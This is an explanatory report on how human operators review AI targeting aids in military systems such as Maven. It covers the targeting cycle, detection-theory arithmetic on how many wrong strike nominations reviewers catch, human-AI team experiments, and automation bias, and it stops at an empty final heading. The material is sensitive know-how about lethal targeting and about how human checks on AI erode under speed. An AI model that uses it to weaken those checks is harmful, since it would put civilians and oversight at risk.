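# Human factors in AI-enabled military systems: how operators contribute to safety, resilience and the prevention of bias

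## What people do in military systems that use AI

Human factors is the study and design of systems around what people can perceive, remember, decide and do. In military systems that use AI, the field covers the people who prepare, run and are accountable for software that recognises objects in images, sorts intelligence, proposes targets or steers weapons. They label the images used to train it, check its output, choose among the options it produces, stop it when it goes wrong and get it working again. Their work can remove the software's errors, leave them uncorrected or add new ones. How often each happens depends on equipment, time and training as well as on the individual.

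### Three kinds of system

Recognition aids pick out objects in sensor data. A computer-vision model scans drone video or satellite pictures and marks whatever resembles a vehicle, launcher or building. In the main American system, the mark is a yellow box on the user's screen, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* by CSIS, a Washington research institute. Armed forces adopted these aids because they collect far more imagery than they can look at. The chief technology officer of Maxar, a satellite company, told CSIS in 2022 that one analyst would need 85 years to review one day of the company's pictures.

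Decision-support systems analyse data and offer classifications, targets or options, which a person accepts or rejects. For example, Israel has used Gospel and Lavender to generate targeting recommendations in Gaza, and Ukraine uses Delta, GisArta and Kropyva to pool battlefield sensor data and recommend actions (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, *What is Human in Judgment?*, 2026).

The best documented of these systems is the Maven Smart System, which Palantir develops for the US Defense Department. It grew out of Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that began in 2017. The platform combines many feeds on one map (179 data sources at US Central Command in 2024, according to CSIS) and displays detections from separate recognition models. A user can select a detected object, compare the aircraft or other weapons within reach by time, distance and fuel, order the strike and watch the result. Users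 can now also query the data in plain language through large language models, which search for patterns across thousands of detections. In October 2026 the US Marine Corps opened the system to all its commands (Terrill, 2026, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*).

Supervised autonomous weapons select and engage targets within limits that people have set, while someone watches and can intervene. Patriot and Aegis, which defend against aircraft and missiles, have long had fully automated modes for attacks too fast or too numerous for people to react to (Breaking Defense, 2024). Much of the human contribution comes before the weapon fires, when the crew chooses the mode.

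### One target, from image to strike

The targeting cycle runs from finding and identifying a possible target to approving, striking and assessing it. The US doctrine *Joint Publication 3-60* (Joint Chiefs of Staff, 2018) divides it into six phases: the commander's objectives and guidance, target development, analysis of the available capabilities, the commander's decision, mission planning and execution, and assessment. NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for Joint Targeting* (2021) uses nearly the same six.

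The first person to influence whether an AI system detects a launcher is the labeller, who marks launchers in old images so that a model can learn what they look like. This work may be done months before the system is used, and in another country. If few of the images show launchers under camouflage nets, the model will probably miss some that are hidden this way, and nothing on the operator's screen will indicate that it has missed them.

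The commander begins the formal cycle by setting priorities, criteria for identifying targets and rules on who may approve what. When the model puts a box around the launcher, an analyst checks the label against other sources. A targeting analyst builds an electronic folder on the launcher. DoD Cyber Exchange's *Joint Targeting Analyst* also lists presenting candidate targets to the intelligence agencies for vetting and writing damage reports after a strike as parts of that job. In NATO practice, the intelligence staff then assess the accuracy of the supporting intelligence, and a validation board decides whether the launcher belongs on the target list. The commander or a delegate chairs the board, supported by operations, intelligence and legal staff. A separate no-strike list holds objects that law or policy protects.

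The legal adviser checks the proposal against the law of war and the rules of engagement, and the answer can depend on whose rules apply. Under NATO's text, a normally civilian object is presumed not to be contributing to military action if there is doubt. The United States entered a reservation against that presumption, so two allied officers with the same picture of a warehouse could apply different rules to it.

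Specialists next match weapons to the launcher and estimate the harm to people and buildings nearby. Under Joint Chiefs of Staff doctrine, a decision about a strike that could kill civilians may not rest solely on a "mechanistic or numeric process". The commander approves, rejects or changes the prioritised list of targets.

Then the launcher drives off. The staff must now deal with it within the current day's operations, using a faster sequence that doctrine calls find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. Operators steer sensors to the launcher and track it. They must identify it again from its observed characteristics, and someone must confirm that the location is right and that striking it still serves the plan. An operator fires on the order of whoever holds the authority to engage.

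After a strike, analysts assess the damage and may recommend another. This step should expose earlier mistakes, but Annett and Giordano (2026) argue in *Losing the Loop*, an essay from the US National Defense University, that staff may infer the result without observing it if evidence of the outcome passes through the same data systems that informed the decision.

Maintainers work throughout the cycle. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), a study of how the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps developed Maven in exercises, describes how soldiers noticed that a recognition algorithm was doing worse as the weather changed. They reported this to the developers, who improved the algorithm across different conditions. The soldiers could do this because they knew what the output should look like and had access to the developers.

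### In, on and out of the loop

Writers on military AI usually describe the human role by its position relative to a "loop" of sensing, deciding and acting. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each action. With a human on the loop, the system acts unless a person stops it. With a human out of the loop, nobody can intervene before the system acts. *What does "human in the loop" actually mean?* (Saxton, 2026) adds a position before the loop for people who shape the data and the model. Saxton, who has worked in defence, notes that "human in the loop" has a precise meaning in machine learning, where people label data, review hard cases and correct outputs. He argues that the phrase lost most of that precision when people began applying it to weapons. US policy calls for appropriate levels of human judgement over the use of force and has never required a human in the loop.

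These terms describe when a person gives approval, but not what that person can see, know or change. Two officers who must each approve the strike on the launcher are both in the loop, even though their situations might be very different. One might have live video, the age of every image, a report on who works in the warehouse and the option of sending a drone back for another look. The other might have one line in a ranked list, with forty more lines waiting. Annett and Giordano stress that software has already narrowed the decision before either officer looks at a screen, by ranking and filtering the information.

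A person can also move from one position to another without the label changing. In *Lucy in the Chocolate Factory*, Hill and Gerras, two professors at the US Army War College, describe officers who clear a backlog by approving recommendations in bundles. Formally, a human approves each strike, but in practice the officers are on the loop, supervising. The essay quotes an Israeli user of Lavender who spent 20 seconds on each target and felt like a mere stamp of approval. Kahn and colleagues think that the early reports of strike decisions within seconds were probably wrong, and that the use of Lavender reflected the confidence levels that commanders had accepted. On that reading, the most important human decision was to set a threshold in advance, which "in the loop" does not describe either.

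More direct control is not always safer either. *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* (Kahn, 2025) gives the example of F/A-18 fighters launching from aircraft carriers. Pilots keep their hands off the stick during a catapult launch because the flight computer sets the angle better than they can, and manual corrections make a crash more likely. According to the flight manual, they should try to stay out of the loop while monitoring closely. However, a catapult launch is a highly regular event, and no enemy is trying to deceive the system.

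### Safety, performance, resilience and bias

Safety here means freedom from harm that the users did not intend, whether to civilians, friendly troops or the crew. Performance means how well and how fast people and machines do the assigned task. Performance can improve while safety declines. For example, a cell that handles twice as many targets at the same error rate also makes twice as many mistakes.

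Resilience is the ability of people and machines together to keep working, adapt and recover when conditions differ from the plan. The soldiers who caught the weather problem provided some of that resilience. A system may perform very well in trials and still have little resilience, and nobody will find out until conditions change.

Bias can refer to model outputs or to human judgement. Model bias is systematic error in a system's outputs that affects some groups, places or situations more than others. For example, a model might mistake farm machinery for launchers mainly in one province, repeatedly putting the people there at risk. Bias in human judgement is systematic error in how people weigh evidence. One form is automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine even when the available evidence shows that it is wrong. Kahn considers such errors of use a greater danger than the technology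 itself. Human bias can also leave model bias uncorrected. An analyst who knows the province may recognise the farm machinery, but one inclined to trust the system will pass on its error.

### Why armed forces want these systems

Advocates most often cite a figure from the 18th Airborne Corps. Probasco reports that the corps's targeting cell of roughly 20 people, using Maven, matched the performance of the cell that handled urgent targets in Operation Iraqi Freedom, the American-led war in Iraq that began in 2003. The earlier cell had more than 2,000 staff and a reputation as the most efficient in US military history.

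The public evidence for this claim is thin. The corps showed the result in exercises, which run from simulations to live fire at practice targets. Probasco interviewed participants and watched one development exercise, but withheld the details of an operational system, so outsiders cannot tell which measure of performance the two cells shared or how many errors each made. The figure has also changed in retelling. Kahn and colleagues describe a hundredfold cut in the time needed for targeting, whereas Probasco compares staff numbers and gives no times. Joe O'Callaghan, the retired colonel who led the work at the corps, gave a smaller ratio. He said that staff could plan an operation on the scale of the Iraq war with a tenth of the people, according to an account that Hvylya's *Palantir's Maven System Plans Iraq-Scale Operations With a Fraction of the Staff* takes from The Economist. His ratio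 is for planning a campaign rather than running a targeting cell, so it neither confirms nor corrects the larger figure.

Some saving of labour is plausible. Drew Cukor, the founding director of Project Maven, said in a 2026 interview that staff used to spend 97 percent of their time gathering data and 3 percent analysing it. A smaller cell might check its targets as carefully as before if the software mainly removes the work of gathering data, but it might check them less carefully if some of the missing 1,980 people used to catch mistakes. It is unclear from the published account which of these happened.

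Speed is the other attraction. Army leaders hope that firing units will one day make 1,000 good decisions an hour on whether to choose or dismiss a target. If 20 people shared that work evenly, each would have 72 seconds per target. In the 2026 war with Iran, US forces used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and more than 2,000 in the first 96. CSIS puts the 24-hour figure at ten times what was possible before Maven. Al-Monitor (2026) cites a later pace of 300 to 500 targets a day. These are counts of targets struck, and they include the school at Minab. CSIS writes that Maven can speed up decisions without loss of rigour or judgement, but it gives no error rates to check this against.

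### Prediction and judgement

The economist Avi Goldfarb and the political scientist Jon Lindsay gave an influential account of what is left for people to do as machines improve. Their paper *Artificial Intelligence in War* (2020) divides a decision into data, prediction, judgement and action. Prediction means filling in missing information from the information at hand, such as recognising a launcher in a blurred image. Judgement means specifying what outcomes are worth, including how much the launcher matters and how much risk to people nearby is acceptable.

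Machine learning lowers the price of prediction. When the price of a good falls, demand rises for whatever people use with it, as cheaper bread increases demand for butter. Prediction needs good data and judgement about its purpose, so both should become more valuable. Someone also has to decide what to do about each new prediction. Goldfarb and Lindsay (2022) add in *Prediction and Judgment* that data and judgement may not be available in war in the way they are in commerce.

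The argument does allow for full automation in some tasks. If a commander can define in advance the exact conditions for an action, one act of judgement covers any number of cases and authority gathers at the top. If not, each case needs its own, and authority spreads down to junior personnel, who must assess the data behind a prediction as well as the politics around it. The 2020 essay sorts military tasks accordingly:

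| | Plentiful data | Sparse data |
|---|---|---|
| Judgement definable in advance | Machines have the advantage (logistics, administration) | Automation is risky (targeting errors) |
| Difficult judgement | People and machines work together (intelligence, planning) | People have the advantage (strategy, command) |

Goldfarb and Lindsay expect most operations to fall outside the top left cell, because combat data are poor and an intelligent enemy will change the problem once a machine has learned to solve it. The enemy may also poison the data, or use disinformation and subversion to undermine the organisation's capacity for judgement.

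Frank Kendall, US Air Force Secretary from 2021 to 2025, has put the opposing view. "If the human is in the loop, you will lose," he said in December 2023, according to the U.S. Air Force's *DAF leaders emphasize adapting AI for warfighting success*. In his view, people could watch the AI but would be too slow if they tried to intervene. By July 2026, according to Military Times' *Let the AI do it* (2026), Kendall was saying that AI should decide whom to kill once it does so better than a person and the service is confident that it does. That condition still leaves people a good deal to do, since Kendall wants them to test the system, set its rules and train on it intensively.

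Hill and Gerras argue that even if people and machines have different strengths, combining them does not necessarily outperform either alone, because a slow component can spoil a fast system. They predict that officers who cannot keep up will bundle decisions, defer to the machine or change its settings without permission, and that each response will make the system less predictable. Their essay draws on psychology and a few accounts of practice, but reports no measurements of military staff working at such speeds.

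The two positions conflict less than they seem to. Goldfarb and Lindsay ask who can supply judgement, while Hill and Gerras ask whether there will be time for it, a factor the table leaves out. A commander can decide nearly everything about intercepting an incoming missile beforehand, so both sides could accept automation there. The launcher beside the warehouse is harder, because the acceptable risk depends on that day's aims and on who is inside. Better models do not remove this difficulty, though they have moved the boundary between human and machine work since 2020. A former Maven technology chief credits language models with helping analysts to interpret an adversary's intent and develop courses of action, which the table assigns to people and machines together.

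Militaries may let a machine act alone for speed, or because jamming has cut the link to its operator. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a report from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, observes that the fragility of current models is most dangerous in the same conditions that make autonomy necessary, when no human fail-safe is available.

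## How much error a human check removes

A test can measure how useful a human check of a machine's output is. An officer who reviews target nominations (the machine's proposals of what to strike) can approve a wrong one or reject a right one. The catch rate, H, is the share of wrong nominations that the officer rejects, and the false rejection rate, F, is the share of right ones rejected. The test must measure both, because an officer who rejected everything would have a perfect catch rate but would also reject every right nomination.

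### The reviewer as a detector

Signal detection theory separates how well an observer can tell two things apart from how readily the observer raises the alarm. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026), a paper on when language models act, sets out the standard version, in which the observer reacts if the evidence that something is wrong exceeds a threshold. To a reviewer, wrong nominations usually look more suspicious than right ones, but the two groups overlap. Sensitivity, d', is the distance between the two groups' averages in units of their spread. The threshold's position, c, is its distance from the midpoint between those averages.

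d' = z(H) − z(F)

c = −(z(H) + z(F)) / 2

The function z converts a share into a position on the bell curve, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. A reviewer with a d' of 0 is guessing. A positive c means the reviewer is reluctant to reject. The formulas assume that both groups have the same spread, which may not be true of real case files.

Suppose a system produces 1,000 nominations and 50 of them are wrong. The invented figures below compare a reviewer who has enough time with one who does not.

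| | Careful review | Hurried review |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong nominations rejected (H) | 80% (40 of 50) | 30% (15 of 50) |
| Right nominations rejected (F) | 10% (95 of 950) | 2% (19 of 950) |
| Nominations approved | 865 | 966 |
| Wrong nominations approved | 10 (1.2%) | 35 (3.6%) |
| Sensitivity d' | 2.12 | 1.53 |
| Threshold c | 0.22 | 1.29 |

With no check, 5 percent of the strikes would be wrong. The hurried reviewer lowers that rate only a little, but a commander who counts output might consider this reviewer the better officer for approving 101 more nominations and losing fewer good targets.

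Haste has changed both sensitivity and threshold. If it had only raised the threshold, a reviewer who rejected 2 percent of the right nominations would still have caught 53 percent of the wrong ones, and about 24 would have passed. So roughly 14 of the 25 additional wrong approvals come from reluctance to reject, and the other 11 from a weaker ability to tell right from wrong. Ordering reviewers to be stricter lowers the threshold but doesn't improve sensitivity, so the hurried reviewer would have to reject about a quarter of the right nominations to catch 80 percent of the wrong ones again. Raising sensitivity requires more time, more skill or better evidence.

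The best threshold depends on how common wrong nominations are and how bad each kind of mistake is. Let R be the number of right nominations for each wrong one (19 here) and K be how many times worse a wrong approval is than a wrong rejection. The threshold that minimizes expected harm is c = ln(R/K) / d'. The careful reviewer's threshold is the best one if K is about 12. The hurried reviewer acts as if K were about 2.6, although probably nobody chose that number. People's attitude to machine advice in general can also move the threshold, which researchers have tested at West Point and in Israel.

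Rejecting a nomination must also have some effect. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) argues that catching errors depends on whether the error is detectable, whether the overseer can recognise it and whether the available interventions work. If a rejected nomination comes back the next morning through another feed and another officer approves it, the first officer's catch rate overstates how much error the check removes.

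### Shared sources and second reviewers

The detection model assumes that the reviewer's impression adds information, but sometimes it does not. Suppose that 20 of the 50 wrong nominations come from outdated database entries, which list buildings as military stores long after they changed use. If the reviewer checks against the same database, these 20 look exactly like right nominations. Sensitivity for them is zero, so the careful reviewer rejects only 10 percent of them, the same share as for right nominations. The reviewer therefore catches 2 of these 20 and 24 of the other 30, and 24 of the 50 wrong nominations pass instead of 10. More time will not help with the database errors unless the reviewer uses it to check a different source.

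If two reviewers each miss 20 percent of wrong nominations and their misses are unrelated, both will miss 4 percent, or 2 of the 50. But if the second reviewer uses the same database as the first, they would approve 16 of the 18 database errors that the first missed and about one of the six other errors the first missed, so about 17 wrong nominations would pass both. If either reviewer can reject a nomination, the second check would also reject another 86 right nominations. Even without a shared source, the cases that one competent person misses tend to be hard for the next one too.

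*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) measured this overlap using more than 41,000 human judgements from ten datasets, on non-military tasks such as diagnosing skin lesions, spotting deepfakes and predicting rearrest. When one person disagreed with a machine that was wrong, a second person who had not seen the machine's answer also disagreed with it only 47 percent of the time.

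They still found that independent judgement beat advice on average. In their procedure, a person and a machine judge separately, and a second person breaks the tie if they disagree. In all ten datasets, this was more accurate than showing people the machine's answer, by 4.45 percentage points overall. The gain came from cases where the machine was right, which were 77 percent of the total. Where the machine was wrong, the procedure was about 12 points less accurate than ordinary advice, because people who saw the machine's advice after reaching the correct answer kept their answer 80 percent of the time. The overall average hides this loss and treats every mistake as equally bad. A targeting staff that fears wrong approvals most might do better to collect more evidence when the person and the machine disagree than to break the tie with a third opinion.

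The rule for combining reviewers' answers matters as well as the number of reviewers. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) found that pooling more annotators' answers reduced misses in almost every condition. It did not reduce them in one condition where targets made up 10 percent of the cases and individual annotators already missed more than half of the targets. A majority vote among three of the hurried reviewers above would catch 22 percent of the wrong nominations, fewer than one reviewer would catch alone. If any of the three could veto a nomination, they would catch 66 percent of the wrong ones and reject 6 percent of the right ones. These figures assume that the three make their mistakes independently. If they relied on the same database, they would tend to make the same mistakes, and the veto would help less.

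### Rare errors

A good machine makes few errors, and people are poor at finding things that seldom appear. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports that in an artificial baggage-screening task, the miss rate rose fourfold when the share of bags containing a target fell from 50 percent to 1 percent. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, untrained observers can miss 40 percent or more of targets that appear in a tenth of cases or fewer, and miss rates can be as high as 30 percent for radiologists and 95 percent for baggage screeners. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* notes that drivers also notice road hazards less often when hazards become rare. These are all visual searches, whereas reviewing a target folder is slower and involves more reasoning, so the effect there may be larger or smaller.

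Some of this effect is habit. When "nothing here" is nearly always the right answer, people begin to give it before they have finished looking. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) treats the effect as a shift of the threshold, and such a shift can be rational. Suppose engineers improve the machine until only 10 of 1,000 nominations are wrong. A reviewer who has the same sensitivity as before (2.12) and weighs the two kinds of mistake in the same way (K of about 12) should now raise the threshold to about 1.0, and would catch only 53 percent of the errors. About 5 wrong nominations would pass, rather than the 2 expected if the catch rate had stayed at 80 percent. The better machine still leads to fewer wrong approvals than the old one, but the reviewer contributes less. A reviewer who kept the old threshold would reject 99 right nominations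 to stop 8 wrong ones, and would soon receive complaints.

This makes the effect hard to remove. *Individual differences* describes earlier experiments in which Wolfe and colleagues tested seven possible remedies, including making people slow down and having two people search together. The only remedy that increased detection was adding occasional bursts in which targets were common and searchers learned whether they had been right. It also increased false alarms, as a lower threshold would.

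### Review capacity

A staff can calculate in advance how long each check will last:

seconds per review = (reviewers on duty × seconds in the period × share of their time spent reviewing) / (nominations × reviews per nomination)

An essay in War on the Rocks puts the time per decision at about 86 seconds, based on the widely cited pace of 1,000 strikes in 24 hours in the war with Iran. That would be right if a single desk made every decision in turn. If ten reviewers were on duty at all times, each spent half their time on review, and each nomination was reviewed twice, 1,000 nominations a day would allow 3.6 minutes per review. Allowing 15 minutes per review would require 42 people on duty at any time, or about 125 over three shifts.

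The average time per review is the total review time divided by the number of nominations, because reviewers also spend time on the ones they reject. Dividing by strikes alone makes the review look more thorough than it was. The average also does not show busy periods. If half the day's nominations arrive in two hours, the people on duty then have one-sixth of the average time for each.

### Whether the pair beats the better of the two

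A reviewer can remove many of the machine's errors and still lower overall accuracy. In the worked example, the machine alone is right in 95 percent of cases. With the careful reviewer, the final decision is right in only 89.5 percent, because the reviewer catches 40 errors but makes 95 wrong rejections. With the hurried reviewer, it is right in 94.6 percent. On accuracy alone, having no reviewer is best, followed by hurried review and then careful review. If a wrong approval is 12 times as bad as a wrong rejection, the order reverses and careful review is best by a wide margin.

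*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone (Hedges' g = 0.64, measured in standard deviations). However, the combinations did worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone (g = −0.23, 95 percent confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). The loss was concentrated in decision tasks, where people choose from a fixed set of options. Tasks that involved creating something showed a gain too small to distinguish from zero.

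The result depended most on whether people or the AI performed better alone. When people were better, combining them helped (g = 0.46), and when the AI was better, it hurt (g = −0.54). One experiment in the set used the same design for different tasks, with an AI that was 73 percent accurate in each. People identified birds correctly 81 percent of the time alone and 90 percent with the AI. With fake hotel reviews, they were right 55 percent of the time alone and 69 percent with the AI, so they would have done better to accept its answer every time. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also better at telling when to overrule the AI.

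Most of the systems in those experiments predate generative AI. The same team's update, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, covers only generative systems and draws on 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers. Combinations of people and AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever of the two did better alone (g = −0.35), although only 171 of the effect sizes came from experiments that also tested the AI alone. AI agents did the searching, reading and data extraction, and the team checked 30 papers at each stage, so individual entries may contain mistakes. Results were better where people and AI handled different parts of the task. This is a correlation, but it fits the detection model, since a person who checks information the machine lacks has an independent source.

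*Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-analyses the 74 papers behind the 2024 result and offers another reason for the poor performance. In most of the experiments, participants never learned whether they had been right. Combined human–AI results were better in the experiments that gave this feedback, though the evidence is tentative. AI explanations were associated with gains when participants received feedback and with losses when they did not. Officers who approve strikes often learn little about the outcome, so the experiments may resemble practice closely in this respect.

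### The Air Force's planning experiments

Since 2025 the US Air Force has compared people and software in a series of two-week events called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming). In each event, software teams built tools, and battle managers, who direct aircraft and match them to tasks, tried the tools in a simulated conflict. A variant called MASH linked several tools.

| Experiment | Task | Speed and volume | Quality |
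|---|---|---|---|
| DASH 1, 2025 | Handling operational dilemmas | 7 times faster, twice as many dilemmas | 3 times as many valid solutions, errors on par with people's |
| DASH 2, July 2025 | Matching weapons to targets | Under 10 seconds, 30 times as many options | Errors on par with people's |
| DASH 3, September 2025 | Generating courses of action | Under 1 minute, against about 19 | Best tool 97% viable and valid, people 48% |
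| MASH, May 2026 | Identifying, matching and planning in sequence | 5 or 6 taskings in the time of one, by a participant's account | Analysis unfinished |

In DASH 1, American and Canadian staff worked through one scenario without AI and then a similar one with it, according to Breaking Defense's *AI Transformational Model accelerates battle staff decision-making ‘seven-fold’ in Air Force experiment*. Some of the improvement could therefore have come from practice.

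Henley reports in *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy* that DASH 2 ended by comparing the speed, quantity and quality of crews' work with and without the tools. Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, according to DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame*. At 30 seconds each, a person would need 50 hours to read 6,000 solutions. In practice the crew sees the top of a ranked list, so the ranking rules out most solutions before the crew checks any. About 70 percent of one company's recommendations were valid, and a single fix would have raised that to more than 90 percent.

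How much a human check helps depends more on the kind of error than on the number of errors. In Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025), Major General Robert Claude described the DASH 2 mistakes as subtle, such as choosing a sensor unsuited to the weather. A plan with the wrong sensor looks much like a plan with the right one, so reviewers will have trouble telling them apart. Even when a machine makes only as many mistakes as a person, its mistakes may be harder to see.

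DASH 3 produced the most striking numbers. DVIDS's *Human-Machine Teaming in Battle Management*, an official account, gives the scores for options that were "viable and tactically valid" but no scoring rule, so it is hard to tell how demanding the standard was. The conditions were also hard on the human planners. According to Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026), the organisers deliberately put crews under stress and gave them unfamiliar problems across several services. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. The company behind the 97 percent score had cleaned up every spreadsheet and translated the written guidance into a form its software could use. Generating courses of action is also only one of 13 steps towards an executable plan. Still, staffs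 in a real war would also be tired and face unfamiliar problems, so the machine's advantage under those conditions is useful to know.

Elizabeth Frost, who leads the work at the Air Force Research Laboratory, told Dayton Daily News in *Air Force advances AI tools* that she expects teams to outperform any person or machine working alone. The published results do not yet test this. A test would require scores for the machine alone, the crew alone and the two together on the same problems, as well as the number of invalid plans that crews rejected. When one side scores 97 percent and the other 48, the meta-analysis suggests that combining them would result in a loss. But planning is partly creative, and crews used the output as a draft to improve. A planner also needs only one good plan from a long list, so wrongly rejecting some good ones does little harm and the threshold for rejection can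 be low. This does not apply to a list of targets, where each approved line may become a strike.

The 2026 events have so far advanced the integration of tools more than they have added evidence about errors. MASH linked three companies' tools so that one tool's output became the next one's input, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*. If each of three steps were right 90 percent of the time and the errors were independent, the whole chain would be right 73 percent of the time. A reviewer who sees only the final plan would have trouble finding the step that failed. In another DASH in July, crews again worked with and without the tools, but the official account, Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*, gives no figures for speed or accuracy. The DASH organisers want future problems to have no perfect answer, which will make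 it even harder to score answers as "valid".

### Volume and restraint

*The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026) describes a danger that remains even if every nomination is right. The argument comes from an article Shereshevsky wrote with Yuval Shany, also a legal scholar. The law of war does not oblige anyone to attack every lawful target. Armed forces have often held back for moral or practical reasons, or because they could not find and process more targets. Decision-support systems weaken this last limit. In their illustration, a human-led process finds 100 lawful targets in a year and an AI system finds 50 a day. Armed forces can then come much closer to the maximum that the law allows, causing far more destruction without violating it.

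A better reviewer can't protect against this, because there is no error to catch. War on the Rocks describes a British practice that comes closer to protecting against it, in which a legal adviser considers whether the force could lawfully strike and a policy adviser considers whether it should. The policy adviser still needs time to do this, and has less of it when there are 50 targets a day.

The number of wrong nominations that get through review also depends on volume. If the rates in the worked example applied, hurried review of 100 nominations a year would let through 3 or 4 wrong ones. Careful review of 50 a day would let through about 180 a year, because the increase in volume outweighs the lower error rate.

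Shereshevsky says the restraint argument is theoretical. When hostility is intense, a state might pursue widespread destruction with or without such systems, and nobody has measured how much difference they make. One remedy he and Shany propose is to presume an AI-assisted strike illegal if the expected civilian harm exceeds a fixed limit, or to allow such harm only for high-value targets. The second option would require defining a high-value target, and either could encourage the defender to place more forces among civilians.

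The case for speed starts from the danger of failing to strike, since a launcher that survives because its nomination waited in a queue may fire on an aircrew or a base. Seck (2026) reports in *AI tool has ‘saved a lot of aircraft’ in Epic Fury* that the commander of US Air Force special operations said an AI tool saved many aircraft in Epic Fury, the American campaign against Iran. This is a commander's judgement, not a controlled comparison, but the effect is plausible. Having more options can also protect crews. A battle manager at DASH 2 realised that a satellite could sometimes replace a reconnaissance aircraft, which would then not have to fly into danger.

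This argument is strongest for imminent threats. If a launcher is preparing to fire, delay can get people on one's own side killed, and the hurried reviewer's implicit K of 2.6 might be about right. That value is far too low for a storehouse that stands in a town and will still be there tomorrow. A staff that reviews both kinds of target in the same queue at the same pace is applying the same threshold to both.

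## When people trust machine advice too much or too little

Lack of time is only one possible reason why the hurried reviewer in the worked example rejected too few nominations. People may also expect too much of machines, or too little. Critics of military AI mostly worry that people expect too much. Hehir (2026), in *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It*, writes that decision-support systems leave people vulnerable to automation bias because people wrongly believe that software surpasses human abilities. Shereshevsky objects that legal and ethical scholars keep repeating this claim without evidence from military decisions and overlook research on the opposite tendency. Four studies published since 2023 have looked for one or both tendencies in military tasks.

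### Two separate failures

Automation bias can cause two kinds of error. In an error of commission, a person follows the machine against the evidence, as when an analyst accepts a model's "launcher" label on a hay trailer although the video shows bales. In an error of omission, a person misses a problem because the machine raised no alert, as when an analyst scrolls past a real launcher because the model drew no box around it. Errors of omission are harder to notice because the screen shows nothing to check.

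Algorithm aversion means rejecting a machine's advice because a machine gave it, even when the advice is good. Between the two failures lies calibrated reliance, which is accepting advice to the degree that the machine's accuracy in the present conditions warrants. In a simple case this has an exact meaning. Suppose a person and a machine each judge whether an aircraft is friendly or hostile, the two answers are equally likely, and their errors are independent. The person is right with probability p and the machine with probability q. When they disagree, the probability that the machine is right is

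q(1 − p) / [q(1 − p) + p(1 − q)]

Someone who is right 77 percent of the time should expect a machine that is right 90 percent of the time to be right in 73 percent of their disagreements. If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, this person should switch to the machine's answer when they disagree. If the machine is right only half the time, the figure drops to 23 percent and the person should ignore the machine's advice.

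Kahn and colleagues reason that strong automation bias rules out algorithm aversion, but that the absence of bias does not produce aversion. The first claim holds for general attitudes, since someone inclined to accept whatever a machine proposes will seldom refuse good advice. But an unskilled or exhausted person can follow wrong advice in one case and reject right advice in the next. Warning staff not to trust the machine makes them more likely to reject its advice but no better at telling good advice from bad, so they may also ignore more of the good advice. Ignoring good advice can be just as deadly as following bad advice. Kahn and colleagues cite the cruiser USS Vincennes, whose crew rejected correct output from its combat system in 1988 and shot down an airliner.

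### Why people lean one way or the other

People may rely too much on machine advice because accepting a ready-made answer takes less effort than reaching their own. *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, an Australian Army paper by Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues (2026), cites the description of the mind as a "cognitive miser", which solves problems in the easiest way available. It also describes moral buffering, in which people defer to a system partly to protect themselves from guilt, since they can share responsibility with those who introduced it if a strike goes wrong. As the stakes rise, people should care less about saving effort but may well care more about avoiding guilt. Kahn and colleagues add that officers who are keenly aware of their own limits in a fast battle may turn to a machine that is supposed to be more accurate and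 miss the signs that it is failing.

People are less willing to trust a machine's advice after seeing a machine make a mistake, when a decision is grave, or when they are confident in their own ability. Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues, in *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, suggest that people prefer their own eyes to an opaque new tool because they have relied on their eyes all their lives.

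Fear of blame could lead operators either to reject a machine's advice or to follow it. According to research that Kahn and colleagues cite, people judge harmful inaction less severely than equally harmful action. Turning down a machine's proposal to strike is inaction, so an officer who fears blame may find that safer than approving it. For a ship's crew with a missile approaching, however, inaction would kill their shipmates, so the same fear might make them follow the machine.

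High accuracy can increase over-reliance. Kahn and colleagues quote a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, who found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. A person who checks answers will soon find a mistake if one in ten is wrong, but if only one in a thousand is wrong, they may check for weeks without finding any and gradually stop looking, as searchers do when targets are rare. However, the review's comparison does not separate accuracy from consistency, and variation alone may keep people alert.

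As with rare errors, a more accurate machine can still lead to fewer wrong decisions overall. Problems arise when conditions change but people keep relying on the machine as before. Suppose a machine errs in 1 percent of cases in open desert and people follow 60 percent of its wrong advice, so that 0.6 percent of decisions go wrong. If the machine moves to a city, where it errs in 20 percent of cases, and people still follow 60 percent of its wrong advice, 12 percent of decisions will go wrong.

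### Knowledge of AI and the willingness to switch

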